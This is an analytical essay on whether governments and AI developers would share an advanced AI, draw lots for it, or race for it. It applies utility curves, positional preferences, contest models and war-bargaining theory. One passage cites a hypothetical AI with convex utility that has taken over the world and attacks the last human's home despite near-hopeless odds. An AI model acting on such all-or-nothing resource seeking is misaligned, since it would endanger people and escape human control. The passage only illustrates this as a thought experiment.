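# Do states and AI developers want to be first for its own sake? Positional and winner-take-all preferences toward advanced AI

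## Shares, lotteries and contests for a shared AI

Governments and companies often describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, above all between the United States and China. A race has a single winner, but states or companies could instead build, own or govern an AI system together and agree on how to divide what it produces, or the power to direct it. Whether they would do so depends on how far they trust each other and who polices the agreement. It also depends on whether each wants to be first for the safety and income that a lead would bring, or for the lead itself.

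In a hypothetical case, two powers of about equal strength are competing to build a dominant AI. Each thinks it has an even chance of getting there first, and both expect the loser to end up with almost nothing. While neither is ahead, a mediator proposes that they run one system jointly and take half each. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives numbers for such a case in its essay *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Each power controls 10 units of resources today. The winner would control 10,000 and the loser 1, while under a power-sharing deal each would have 5,000.

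### Principals, shares and draws

Each of the two powers is a *principal*, a party whose wishes an AI has the job of serving. Companies and individuals can be principals too. A *shared AI* is one advanced system, or one jointly governed project, that serves several principals on agreed terms. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes one for states, under multilateral oversight that every member could verify. A principal's *share* is the fraction of the output, or of the decision power, that the terms guarantee it, from 0 to 1. The two fractions can differ. For example, a small member might receive a tenth of the income but have an equal vote.

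In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study how one machine could serve several principals, building on a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If the principals agree on how likely each outcome is, and no other plan would help one of them without hurting another, the machine is in effect maximising a weighted sum of what they want. The weights are fixed and act as shares of decision power. Critch and Russell proved that if the principals disagree about the odds, the weights must instead shift towards whichever principal's expectations better fit what the machine observes. Two powers with different forecasts would therefore be betting part of their influence on those forecasts, even under a deal that looked like an equal split.

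They could also gamble openly. A *lottery* is a random draw, with agreed odds, that uses up no resources and gives one principal everything or a larger share. The AI itself can make the draw. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) describes a system that generates a random number at the start, uses it to choose between two policies at odds the players have negotiated, and follows the chosen policy permanently. A *contest* is a struggle that uses up resources, such as a race or a war, and whose winner takes the prize. At even odds, a coin toss and a race offer the same chance of the 10,000 units, but the race also costs money and, if the competitors hurry, reduces safety.

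### What half is worth

Economists and philosophers mostly use expected utility theory to compare a sure half with a gamble on everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, for how good the party finds it. For each option, the party multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total.

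Suppose each power cares about the order of magnitude of its holdings, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If utility is measured in factors of ten, 10,000 units has a utility of 4 and a single unit has a utility of 0. An even chance of either has an expected utility of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. The offered half, 5,000 units, has a utility of about 3.7. Such a power should therefore take the half, and should prefer any guaranteed share above 100 units to the gamble.

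A party's valuation is *concave* if each added unit is worth less to it than the last. Household money works this way for most people, since the first thousand pounds of the month pays the rent and the fifth pays for a better sofa. A party with a concave valuation prefers a guaranteed share over a gamble with the same average. A party has *linear returns* if it values each added unit as much as the last, like a charity that buys identical mosquito nets at a fixed price. For such a party, half of everything is worth the same as a 50% chance of everything. In Forethought's example, it would hardly care whether it got the gamble or the deal, because the gamble averages 5,000.5 units and the deal 5,000.

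Under a *convex* valuation, the reverse of a concave one, each added unit is worth more than the last, so gambles become attractive. Two stranded travellers who each have half the fare home, for example, do better to toss a coin for all the money, because half a fare is no use to either of them. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an informal online essay, describes an imaginary society of such people, who pool their money and give it all to one member chosen at random. A reader's comment on the essay extends the idea to AI systems with steeply convex preferences, which might toss a coin weighted by their relative power, with the loser giving up everything. The essay's guess is that people are convex when they have very little, concave for a long stretch above that, and linear when they have a great deal. Even as a guess, this is a useful warning against assuming that one curve fits a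 party at every scale.

### Being first and being in control

On all three curves, a party's satisfaction depends only on its own holdings. A power with 5,000 units is equally satisfied whether its rival has 50 or 5,000. A party with a *positional preference*, however, cares how its holdings compare with others'.

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He never defined it precisely, but *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality, such as Old Master paintings and leadership jobs. Economic growth cannot produce more of them, so people compete for their place in the queue. Hirsch also thought that shared leadership was less enjoyable than sole leadership, much as a road is less pleasant with traffic on it. If presidents or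 chief executives feel that way about directing an AI, half the decision power is worth less than half as much to them as sole control. Their valuation of power is then convex even if they don't compare themselves with a rival.

The American economist Robert Frank kept Hirsch's term but redefined a positional good as one whose value depends heavily on comparison. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) offers a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000, and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. He reports that most people pick the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks of holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one, most take the four weeks. So people care much more about rank in housing than in leisure. Frank likens the result to an arms race. A country with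 less to consume than its rival may feel some discomfort, but a country with fewer weapons may lose its independence, so both countries overspend on weapons.

Positional preferences come in at least two strengths. A *rank preference* is a preference for being first by any margin, however small, while a *dominance preference* is a preference for a lead large enough to control the others. An even split of a shared AI would satisfy neither. A 51–49 split would satisfy a principal with a rank preference, if it could find a partner willing to take the 49%. The same split would do almost nothing for a principal that wants dominance, because no one controls a rival that holds 49% of an advanced AI.

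### "We must win"

Tyssedal takes from Hirsch the point that fixed supply alone is enough to cause wasteful competition, even among people indifferent to status. Frank similarly argues that the positional races in his examples stem less from envy than from the fact that many rewards depend on rank. Parents who stretch their budget for a bigger house, for example, may only want a decent school.

For AI, we need to distinguish winner-take-all situations from winner-take-all preferences. In a winner-take-all situation, the leader ends up with nearly everything, whatever the parties prefer. A founder who would swap a sure half of an industry for a one-in-three chance of owning all of it has a winner-take-all preference, even in a market with room for ten firms. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, similarly distinguishes the economic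 capacity to dominate from any political intent to do so.

The other distinction is between two motives: wanting the lead for the safety, income or influence it brings (*instrumental* concern for position) and wanting it for itself (*intrinsic* concern). A speaker with either motive may hold either picture of the world, so a head of government who declares "we must win" could mean any of four things.

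| | The loser ends up with almost nothing | The loser remains a strong second |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants what the lead brings** | We must win, or they will rule us. | We must win, because the leader gets the best contracts. |
| **Wants the lead itself** | We must win, because someone will rule and we want it to be us. | We must win, because we are a country that comes first. |

A shared AI with sound guarantees could satisfy the speaker in the top left, who is motivated by fear, and perhaps the one in the top right, if half the joint income matched what a leader would earn alone. An equal share would not give either speaker in the bottom row what they want. Real slogans seldom show which cell a speaker belongs in. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!",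 a line that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes as part of a growing race narrative. Trump's line points to the left-hand column, but neither statement identifies the row.

### Would AI give anyone a decisive advantage?

Writers disagree about which column is right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but explains why others expect AI to provide such a lead. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task, could take over most or all labour. Large numbers of these systems working together would speed up research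 and growth, and a big enough economic and technological lead becomes a military one. If AI also improves AI, in a process called an intelligence explosion, a short head start could turn into a long one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a further step, in which the leader makes its position permanent by forcibly shutting down every other AI programme. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, treats the first-mover advantage as almost permanent for the winner and fatal for the loser.

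Some of the doubters' arguments do not depend on AI progress being slow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that dominance may require a very large lead. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Such a lead is hard to keep while state spies can steal models, and a rival that sees itself losing can turn to sabotage or missile strikes on data centres. A critique in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, adds that rivals rapidly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, and that AI products show few of the network effects that might lock in a market leader.

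Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives military reasons to doubt that advanced AI would bring a decisive advantage. A country that can hide its nuclear weapons, and needs to land only one, can still deter a far more intelligent enemy. In Ukraine, each new drone tactic has prompted jamming or netting to counter it. And a lack of firepower was not why the United States failed to remake Afghanistan and Iraq. The nuclear argument is the strongest of these, and also the one that believers in a decisive advantage attack most directly. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence impenetrable. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence.

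Sytsma modelled two competing economies in which the leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead. In about a fifth of 4,000 simulated runs, the two returned to parity. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, and 96% of those extreme cases included a self-reinforcing term for AI improving AI. These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew many of the parameters from deliberately wide ranges, lacking data to narrow them, and assumed that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. The 96% still points to the main question, which is whether AI-driven AI research widens a lead faster than rivals can erode it through copying, theft or sabotage. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of that feedback are arguably already visible in the role that AI coding agents now play in building AI.

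A government's motives depend more on what it believes about all this than on who is right. A government that expects the loser to end up at the winner's mercy has a reason to race even if it doesn't care about winning for its own sake.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorists can use a model to work out what would follow if a party had certain preferences, but not to discover which preferences it has. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing, which they reject, as a table of payoffs. A power that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Racing is then the best choice whatever the rival does, but the payoffs already assume that a power prefers victory to joint restraint. If the 4 and the 3 are swapped, a power that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back as well. The mathematics gives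 no reason to think that either ranking better describes Washington or Beijing. Formal models are more useful for finding the conditions under which the best choice changes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies the size of the winner's advantage, among other things. In its model, a moratorium starts to serve a state's own interest once the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy.

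Strategy papers and speeches show what leaders profess, usually to an audience that controls budgets or votes. An actual refusal to share is stronger evidence because conduct is harder to fake, but it can still have more than one explanation. Forethought's essay notes that a power that became confident it could take most resources by breaking a deal would have strong reason to break it. A government that foresees this may turn down an offer of half because it distrusts the other side.

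Experiments come closest to isolating a preference, because the experimenter sets the stakes and can remove fear as a motive. But the subjects are mostly private individuals, and the prizes are small or imaginary. Frank's pair of questions also shows that one result may not carry over to another, since people who gave up floor space to be ahead of their neighbours would not give up holidays for the same purpose.

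## Which preferences make a lottery better than a guaranteed share

Suppose a principal is guaranteed a share s of a shared AI, and its only rival holds the rest, 1 − s. A mediator offers to replace this agreement with a lottery for the whole system, which the principal wins with probability s. For example, a principal with a 30% share would get a 30% chance of everything. The lottery is fair in the sense that the principal's expected share is still s.

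Whether the principal accepts depends on how it values the possible results, and a short formula can express each way of valuing them. Unless attributed to a named author, the formulas and figures here illustrate what a preference would imply and do not estimate what any government or company wants.

### Principals that look only at their own holdings

A state or developer whose returns are linear in its share of the system is indifferent between a guaranteed share of any size and a lottery for the whole system with the same expected share. Its choice then depends on other factors, such as the difficulty of running a joint project.

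It may also matter whether the same resources can serve both parties' purposes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons for pessimism about this. If two parties each want to turn as many resources as possible into one particular thing, a compromise rarely gives either of them more than it could produce with its own share. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could be an exception, because they could build a society of beings that have both. But two people who agree that worship matters most and disagree about the deity can't serve both aims with the same resources. Two governments that both want to direct the same AI seem more like the worshippers. Forethought also expects linear returns to become more common, partly because very rich people may turn to whichever of their wants is slowest to be satisfied.

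The usual case for sharing assumes concave valuations, meaning that each additional unit of control is worth less than the last. The writer Brian Tomasik explains that a party with limited control meets its most important concerns first, so further control goes to things it cares about less. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), he imagines two movements racing to build the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if the habitats disappear. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so a race at even odds is worth 50 to each. But the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of everything for diversity. Tomasik guesses that each side might value that outcome at about 60.

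Forethought's example of two great powers, in which the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, can be extended to any odds. Utility is the base-10 logarithm of a power's holdings, so a power that wins with probability p has an expected utility of 4p and would exchange the gamble for a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. At even odds, this is 100 units, so both powers would accept any division that gives each of them at least 1% of the total. Both prefer an equal split to the gamble unless one of them has more than about a 92% chance of winning. Above that, a deal is still possible, but the favourite needs more than half. With a 99% chance of winning, it would insist on about 91% of the total.

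On these figures, both powers also have a reason to settle early. At even odds, 9,800 of the 10,000 units are left over once each power has received the minimum it would accept. That surplus falls to about 6,000 if one power's chance of winning rises to 90%, and to fewer than 900 at 99%. Forethought shows that, on average, the surplus can only shrink as the powers learn more about who is ahead. The favourite might still prefer to wait, because its bargaining position should improve, but the weaker power can compensate it for signing now and still be better off than if they waited.

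The model assumes that both powers are averse to risk, that they agree on the odds, and that without a deal one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Agreement on the odds matters less than what the loser keeps. If each power were 90% sure of its own victory, each would demand at least 3,981 units, and 10,000 would still cover both demands. At even odds, the gamble is worth the square root of the product of the two prizes. If the loser kept 1,000 units instead of 1, that value would rise from 100 units to about 3,160. An equal split would still be better, but by much less. The advantage of sharing in the model therefore comes largely from the assumption that the loser keeps almost nothing.

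*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a binding agreement between the United States and China. Each would promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won the race to superintelligence. The paper's reason is that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it. This holds in Forethought's model, where the one-in-five chance is worth about 6 units and the guaranteed fifth is worth 2,000. But the claim depends on a party's preferences, and it fails for a party with a convex valuation.

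Tomasik describes an agent that would prefer the lottery. It wants to build one enormous happy brain and believes that the brain's value grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter within reach, a guaranteed half yields a brain worth (M/2)², or M²/4. A 50% chance of all the matter is worth M²/2 on average, twice as much. The agent would need a guaranteed share of at least about 71% of the matter to give up the coin toss. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but advises caution about the possibility.

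The more steeply an agent's utility curves upward, the worse the odds it will accept. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes an AI whose utility doubles with every added unit of resources. It has taken over the world except for one townhouse, where the last human lives, guarded by a bomb that would destroy everything. The AI attacks even though it has only a one-in-80-billion chance of seizing the house safely. Readers of the essay suggested that few such agents would hold any power, because an agent that repeatedly stakes everything it has will soon lose it.

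A convex party can still make a deal if the size of the prize is uncertain. The same essay describes two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, who will either both be poor, with 10 gold pieces each, or both be rich, with 40. Amicus has a concave valuation and Vespasian a convex one. They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus money if they are poor, and that Amicus will give him the same amount if they are rich. Both prefer this to keeping their own money. Two principals sharing an AI could use similar terms, so that the cautious one gets most of a modest system and the bold one gets most of a hugely productive one. They would miss this bargain if they each took a fixed percentage.

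### Principals that compare themselves with a rival

The simplest positional formula subtracts the rival's holdings, weighted by k, from one's own: s − k(1 − s). International relations theorists use a similar formula for states that worry about relative gains, meaning what one state gets from a deal compared with what the other gets. Because the formula is linear in s, the principal is indifferent between a guaranteed share s and a fair draw that gives it everything with probability s, however large k is. Winning the draw is worth 1 and losing it is worth −k, so its average value is s − k(1 − s), the same as the value of the guaranteed share.

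The weight k matters when a deal changes the total. Suppose a joint project would bring the principal one extra unit and its rival two. The principal values that at 1 − 2k, so it refuses if k is above 0.5. If the project brought each of them one unit, the principal would refuse only if k were above 1, because only then would the rival's gain outweigh its own. A government with k at 0.7 would therefore reject the lopsided project and accept the balanced one, but it would have no preference for a lottery over a guaranteed share. Someone who saw only the refusal could easily conclude that the government wanted everything.

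If the principal instead cares about how many times larger its holdings are than its rival's, the formula is s/(1 − s), which is convex over its whole range. An equal split gives a ratio of 1. An even draw between 90% and 10% gives 9 or one ninth, for an average of about 4.6. With Forethought's prizes, the winner would have 10,000 times as much as the loser, so a principal with this preference would give up an equal split for about a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. It's hard to believe that any government values being 10,000 times richer than its rival 100 times as much as being 100 times richer.

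A more plausible version takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' shares, so that each doubling of the ratio adds the same value. A leader with 70% would then accept an even chance of 90% or 50%, because in base 10 its current share is worth 0.37 and the gamble averages 0.48. A laggard with 30% would decline an even chance of 50% or 10%, because its current share is worth −0.37 and the gamble averages −0.48. Each extra point of share adds more value as the leader nears total control, while the laggard would lose more by falling towards zero than it would gain by drawing level.

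Two great powers with log-ratio preferences would also lose the surplus in Forethought's model. An equal split is worth 0 to each of them, and so is an even gamble that yields +4 or −4. If one power's chance of winning rises to 60%, it will want at least 86% of the total, and its rival will concede at most 86%. Only that division is acceptable to both, and neither prefers it to the gamble, because any change that benefits one power harms the other by the same amount.

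*An Abstract Model of Historical Processes* (Poulshock, 2016) defines a utility for agents that want both power and superiority. It divides the square of an agent's size by the sum of all the agents' squared sizes, then multiplies the result by the square root of the agent's size. The fraction represents dominance, and the square root represents the diminishing value of growth. If the total size is 1, an agent with everything scores 1, while two equal agents score 0.35 each. A coin toss for everything averages 0.5, so both prefer the toss. If the split is instead 20% to 80%, the smaller agent prefers a 20% chance of everything, which averages 0.20, to keeping its share, which scores 0.03. The larger agent narrowly prefers keeping its share, which scores 0.84, to an 80% chance of everything, which averages 0.80. Only the laggard gambles in this case, which is the reverse of the log-ratio result.

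Poulshock calls his model hypothetical, and the preference for a coin toss depends on its details. At the lowest exponent he allows, the two equal sides are indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed share. Even so, two reasonable-looking formulas for wanting to dominate imply different answers about which side would rather gamble. Knowing that a government cares about relative power is therefore not enough to predict whether it would refuse a share.

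### The value of a tie

A pure rank preference can be represented by giving first place a value of 1 and second place a value of 0. A principal with this preference refuses any lottery that might lose it the lead if it is guaranteed a 51% share, but accepts any lottery if it is guaranteed 49%, because it can't do worse than second place. If the guaranteed shares are equal, its choice depends on how much it values a tie. A lottery with even odds of first place has an expected value of one half, so the principal prefers the lottery if it values a tie at less than that and prefers to share if it values a tie at more.

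A country that wants to be "second to none" is satisfied by a tie, while one that wants to be "number one" may not be. *Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2024) models the same difference for goods such as luxury brands and priority boarding. In the model, a buyer's status is the number of people below them plus some fraction of those on the same level. If the fraction is zero, putting people on the same level lowers total status, and buyers as a group do best with a complete ranking. If it is one, putting everyone on a single level gives them all the highest status. If it is one half, merging levels leaves total status unchanged.

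Contests with many ranks add a complication. According to *Pure Rank Preferences and Variation in Risk-Taking Behavior*, by Stark, Budzinski and Jakubek, people who care only about their rank in wealth are more willing to take risks to rise if they are already near the top. With two contestants, the leader has no higher rank to gain.

A third principal generally strengthens the case for sharing. Suppose three principals hold equal thirds and could instead enter a draw that gives one of them everything. The linear principal is still indifferent. The principal with a pure rank preference now has only a one-in-three chance of winning the draw, so it prefers a three-way tie if it values the tie at more than a third of a victory. A government that values a tie at 0.4 of a victory would therefore draw lots against one rival but share with two. In Forethought's model, a one-in-three chance of the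 10,000 units is worth about 22 units for certain, down from 100 at even odds, while the guaranteed share falls only from 5,000 to 3,333.

Comparison with the strongest rival has a similar effect. With one rival, the principal that subtracts k times its rival's holdings was indifferent between the draw and an equal share. With two, if it subtracts only k times the larger rival's holdings, equal thirds are worth (1 − k)/3 and the draw is worth (1 − 2k)/3. It therefore prefers to share, because the draw gives everything to one party, and two times in three that party is a rival.

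### How much would first place have to be worth?

Governments presumably care about both resources and rank. Forethought's model can include both if we add a bonus, b, for being ahead, with nothing extra for a tie. An equal split then gives each power a utility of 3.70, while an all-or-nothing gamble at even odds gives an expected 2 from resources plus half of b. The gamble is better only if b is above about 3.40. For comparison, the difference in utility between 10,000 units and 1 is 4.

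That is a very large bonus. A power would have to value being first, for its own sake, almost as much as the difference between owning nearly everything and owning nearly nothing. It would have to value being first as much as a 2,500-fold increase in its resources.

But a power may not need everything to count as being ahead. If 90% is enough, the two powers can draw lots for who gets 9,000 units and who gets 1,000. The loser is still rich, so the gamble sacrifices much less material utility, and a bonus of about 0.44 for being ahead makes it worthwhile. If 51% is enough, the gamble sacrifices almost no material utility.

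| What the winner and loser of the draw receive | Bonus above which the draw beats an equal split | The same bonus as an increase in resources |
|---|---|---|
| 5,100 and 4,900 | 0.0002 | 1.0004 times |
| 7,500 and 2,500 | 0.12 | 1.3 times |
| 9,000 and 1,000 | 0.44 | 2.8 times |
| 9,900 and 100 | 1.40 | 25 times |
| 10,000 and 1 | 3.40 | 2,500 times |

A rank preference thus supports a lottery over a small margin. If any lead earns a power a bonus of 1, it should accept a coin toss over who gets the larger share of a 51–49 split. It should refuse to stake everything, because that would put more of its resources at risk without making it any more "first". Only a dominance preference can support a lottery for nearly everything, and only if the bonus is big enough. If only total control earns the bonus, a bonus of 1 is too small, and the power should take the equal split.

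There may be a way to satisfy rank preferences without gambling the resources. If a government wants the title, the chair or the headquarters, the parties could divide the resources equally and draw lots for the honour, or take turns holding it. Each would then have a chance of the bonus and keep its equal share. This would not help if being ahead meant having more computing power than the rival.

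With logarithmic returns, the bonus for being first has to outweigh the concavity of the logarithm before a principal prefers the lottery. A principal with linear returns is already indifferent between a guaranteed half and a coin toss for everything, so any net pleasure in being ahead makes it prefer the toss, and every threshold in the table's middle column falls to zero. If Forethought is right that great wealth makes returns more linear, a preference for first place that is too weak to change a principal's choice today could change it later.

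So far, coming second has carried no penalty beyond the lost resources. Suppose instead that the power dislikes being behind as much as it likes being ahead, so that the loser of the draw gets −b. At even odds the bonus and the penalty cancel, so the all-or-nothing gamble is again worth 2, well below the equal split's 3.70, however large b is. The equal split beats the draw in every row of the table. A power can therefore care intensely about rank and still prefer to share. To justify the all-or-nothing gamble, the bonus for being first would have to exceed the penalty for being second by more than 3.40. If the penalty is larger than the bonus, the equal split beats the gamble by more than it did when the power didn't care about rank.

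This is the same as the result about ties, since a matching penalty places a tie exactly halfway between first and second. It also means that strong language about falling behind is weak evidence for a winner-take-all preference, because a government that dreads second place, out of fear or pride, has a reason to welcome an arrangement in which nobody comes second.

### Vast growth and the scarcity of first place

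The most optimistic argument for sharing comes from the engineer and writer Eric Drexler, who believes AI could multiply the world's productive capacity so greatly that fighting over shares would look foolish. His talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2018) starts with two parties dividing one unit of resources. If the total grows by half and one party takes 90% of it, the other ends up worse off than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, a party left with a tenth is still far richer than it was at the start. He concludes that taking everything would then give a party little more utility than a reasonable share, and that the attempt would risk a conflict in which it could lose what it had.

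Suppose two parties each start with half a unit of resources and value their resources by the base-10 logarithm. If the total grows by half, an equal share brings a gain of 0.18 and a 90% share a gain of 0.43. If it grows a thousandfold, the gains are 3.00 and 3.26. If a party that tries to take 90% and fails is left where it started, trying is better than accepting an equal share only when it succeeds more than 41% of the time in the first case and more than 92% in the second. The required odds would be higher if failure meant war.

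The logarithm alone does not make people less greedy as they get richer. The step from 50% to 90% is worth 0.26 in both cases, and only becomes small compared with what the party would gain by agreeing. Drexler's 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds that most people would care much more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about getting a windfall of $200 million instead of $100 million, although the two are equal under the logarithmic formula. If he is right, the formula understates his case, at least for people deciding from where they stand today. The argument requires them to foresee the whole expansion and decide once. If they made a series of small decisions, each about the next few per cent of growth, the old incentives would remain.

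The positional reply applies Hirsch's point about growth to first place. Xiao quotes his line that "what each of us can achieve, all cannot". *Polycentric status contests* goes further and argues that zero-sum contests over position become more prominent as societies grow richer and meet their basic needs.

Drexler anticipates part of this objection. In the talk he suggests that AI could end poverty while preserving relative wealth, so that billionaires would build starships and the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. In the later essay he concedes that concern for relative status can limit how far goals align, though he thinks a huge rise in living standards would soften it. This is a fair answer for people who accept their current rank, but it is less useful when two powers both want to be first, because preserving the existing ranking satisfies only one of them.

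The bonus model supports part of Drexler's argument. Growth makes it less sensible to stake everything, even for a power that loves being ahead. If the total grows another thousandfold, from 10,000 units to 10 million, while the loser of an all-or-nothing gamble still gets 1 unit, the bonus needed to justify that gamble rises from 3.40 to 6.40. But a gamble between getting 90% and 10% of the total needs a bonus of 0.44 whatever the total is, because both prizes grow in proportion to it.

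Drexler also lists satiation among the forces that favour agreement, because some wants are easy to fill. That is true for a party with no interest in rank, but satiation can work against agreement if the party cares even slightly about rank. If 1,000 units would meet all of a government's material wants, it loses nothing material by choosing a lottery between 9,000 and 1,000 over a guaranteed share, so its desire to be ahead decides the choice.

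Drexler is more guarded about the desire for power over others, which he says "remains problematic" and connects to the security worries of unequal parties. He hopes for defences good enough that one party's resources need not threaten another, however unequal they are. Such defences would reassure a government that wanted a lead only for protection, but would obstruct one that wanted to control its rival. No amount of growth would let two governments each control the other.

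## Why a party would fight for everything instead of drawing lots

Two governments that want control can't both have it, but that doesn't explain why they would race or go to war, since they could toss a coin and avoid the losses. Wanting everything can explain why a party refuses a guaranteed share of a shared AI, but not, by itself, why it would also refuse a fair draw for the whole system.

### War as an expensive draw

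Political scientists have studied the same puzzle in wars. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight when they know beforehand that both will suffer losses. He argued that an explanation has to show what stops the two sides from agreeing on a settlement that avoids those losses, not just that war might be worth the losses to one side or both.

In his example, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. A fight is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both do better under any division that gives each more than $30. In general, a side should accept any share larger than its chance of winning minus its costs. The two chances add up to 1 and both sides have costs, so the smallest shares they should accept add up to less than the whole prize.

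Fearon's argument depends on three premises. There must be one true probability that a given side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Both sides must like a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of winning all of it. And they must be able to divide the prize as finely as they want.

A dominance preference seems to break the last two premises, because it favours the gamble over an equal split and dividing the prize more finely would not help. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been so fond of gambling, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. He compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler who accepts one bet after another until the state is gone. He also doubts that many prizes are indivisible. States can pay each other, as the United States paid for Louisiana and Alaska, or settle several disputes at once. If a dispute has only two possible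 outcomes, they can alternate or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars between families by holding lotteries for construction contracts.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the argument needs neither of those two premises. Suppose two states dispute a territory that they can't divide. One has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War is worth 0.48 of the territory to the stronger state and 0.32 to the weaker one. Drawing lots at 60 to 40 is worth 0.60 and 0.40, so both states do better. Powell extends this to any costly way of settling a dispute, however complicated, provided that both sides know the odds.

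The draw gives each side the same chance of each outcome as the war would, without the damage of fighting, so it suits even states that love risk. It also suits states that want to rank first or dominate others, because they would be as likely to come first or gain control through the draw as through the war.

The argument assumes that the parties want to avoid the costs of a race. A principal that cares only about rank is indifferent between drawing lots and a race that impoverishes both sides equally, because the race leaves their ranking unchanged. A principal that subtracts k times its rival's holdings from its own may even prefer the race. If the race costs each side one unit, the principal loses 1 and gains k from its rival's loss, so it prefers the race if k is above 1. That would be an extreme preference, though, because it means a government would pay a billion dollars to make its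 rival lose a billion.

### How a contest burns half the prize

Each side in a race spends partly because the other does, so the cost isn't fixed in advance like the $20 in the example. In a model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one party spends x, the other spends y and the prize is V, the first party nets Vx/(x + y) − x on average. An extra dollar increases its expected winnings by Vy/(x + y)², so it stops spending when that amount falls to one dollar. If the parties are alike, each stops at V/4.

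Two parties competing for a $100 billion prize each spend $25 billion, which together is half the prize. Each has an even chance of winning, so each nets $25 billion on average. If they tossed a coin instead, each would net $50 billion on average.

Now suppose that each party also values winning for its own sake at another $100 billion. They compete as if the prize were $200 billion, so each spends $50 billion and together they spend as much as the system is worth. The coin toss now saves each party $50 billion instead of $25 billion. So a stronger desire to win makes the contest more wasteful and gives both parties more reason to draw lots.

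The model treats all spending as lost, which is too pessimistic for AI. Companies sell their AI models while they race, and some of the chips and power stations would still be useful to the loser. If the rivals recover most of their spending, drawing lots saves them little, and even a small worry about it may deter them.

The parties may also value the prize differently. If one values it at $200 billion and the other at $100 billion, the keener party spends about $44 billion, the other spends about $22 billion, and the keener party wins two times in three. Both would do better with a draw that gave the keener party the same two-to-one odds without the spending. The keener party would even accept a coin toss, which is worth $100 billion to it, because the contest is worth only about $89 billion. But if it valued the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival did, it would prefer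 the contest to a coin toss and hold out for better odds. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much it wants to win.

### Losers who can still fight

Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration. Two companies in a contract dispute can save legal fees by letting an arbitrator decide, but only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. The obstacle for states is that they can't commit themselves to accepting the result, because no court above them can enforce it. Powell therefore concludes that indivisible prizes and risk-loving leaders don't cause war by themselves.

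If nobody enforces a draw, the two parties in the $100 example can stake only part of the sum on it. A fight is still worth $30 to the loser, so it will fight unless the winner leaves it at least $30. The most unequal split that both would honour is therefore $70 for the winner and $30 for the loser.

A coin toss that gives the winner $70 and the loser $30 won't satisfy a principal that wants dominance, because the winner still wouldn't control the loser. If nobody can enforce a lottery in which the winner takes everything, the principal can get dominance only by fighting.

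A principal with a rank preference has more options. Suppose each side would pay an extra b dollars to be ahead. Fighting is then worth 30 + b/2 to the loser of a coin toss, so the winner has to leave the loser at least that much to avoid a fight. If b is $20, they can toss a coin to decide who gets $60 and who gets $40. If b is $40, the winner would have to leave the loser half the money, and neither would be ahead. Above $40, which is twice what fighting costs each side, neither a split nor drawing lots will prevent a fight. With a reliable enforcer, the same two parties would prefer drawing lots to fighting at any value of b. A strong desire to be first therefore makes a fight more likely, but only if the parties can't make binding agreements.

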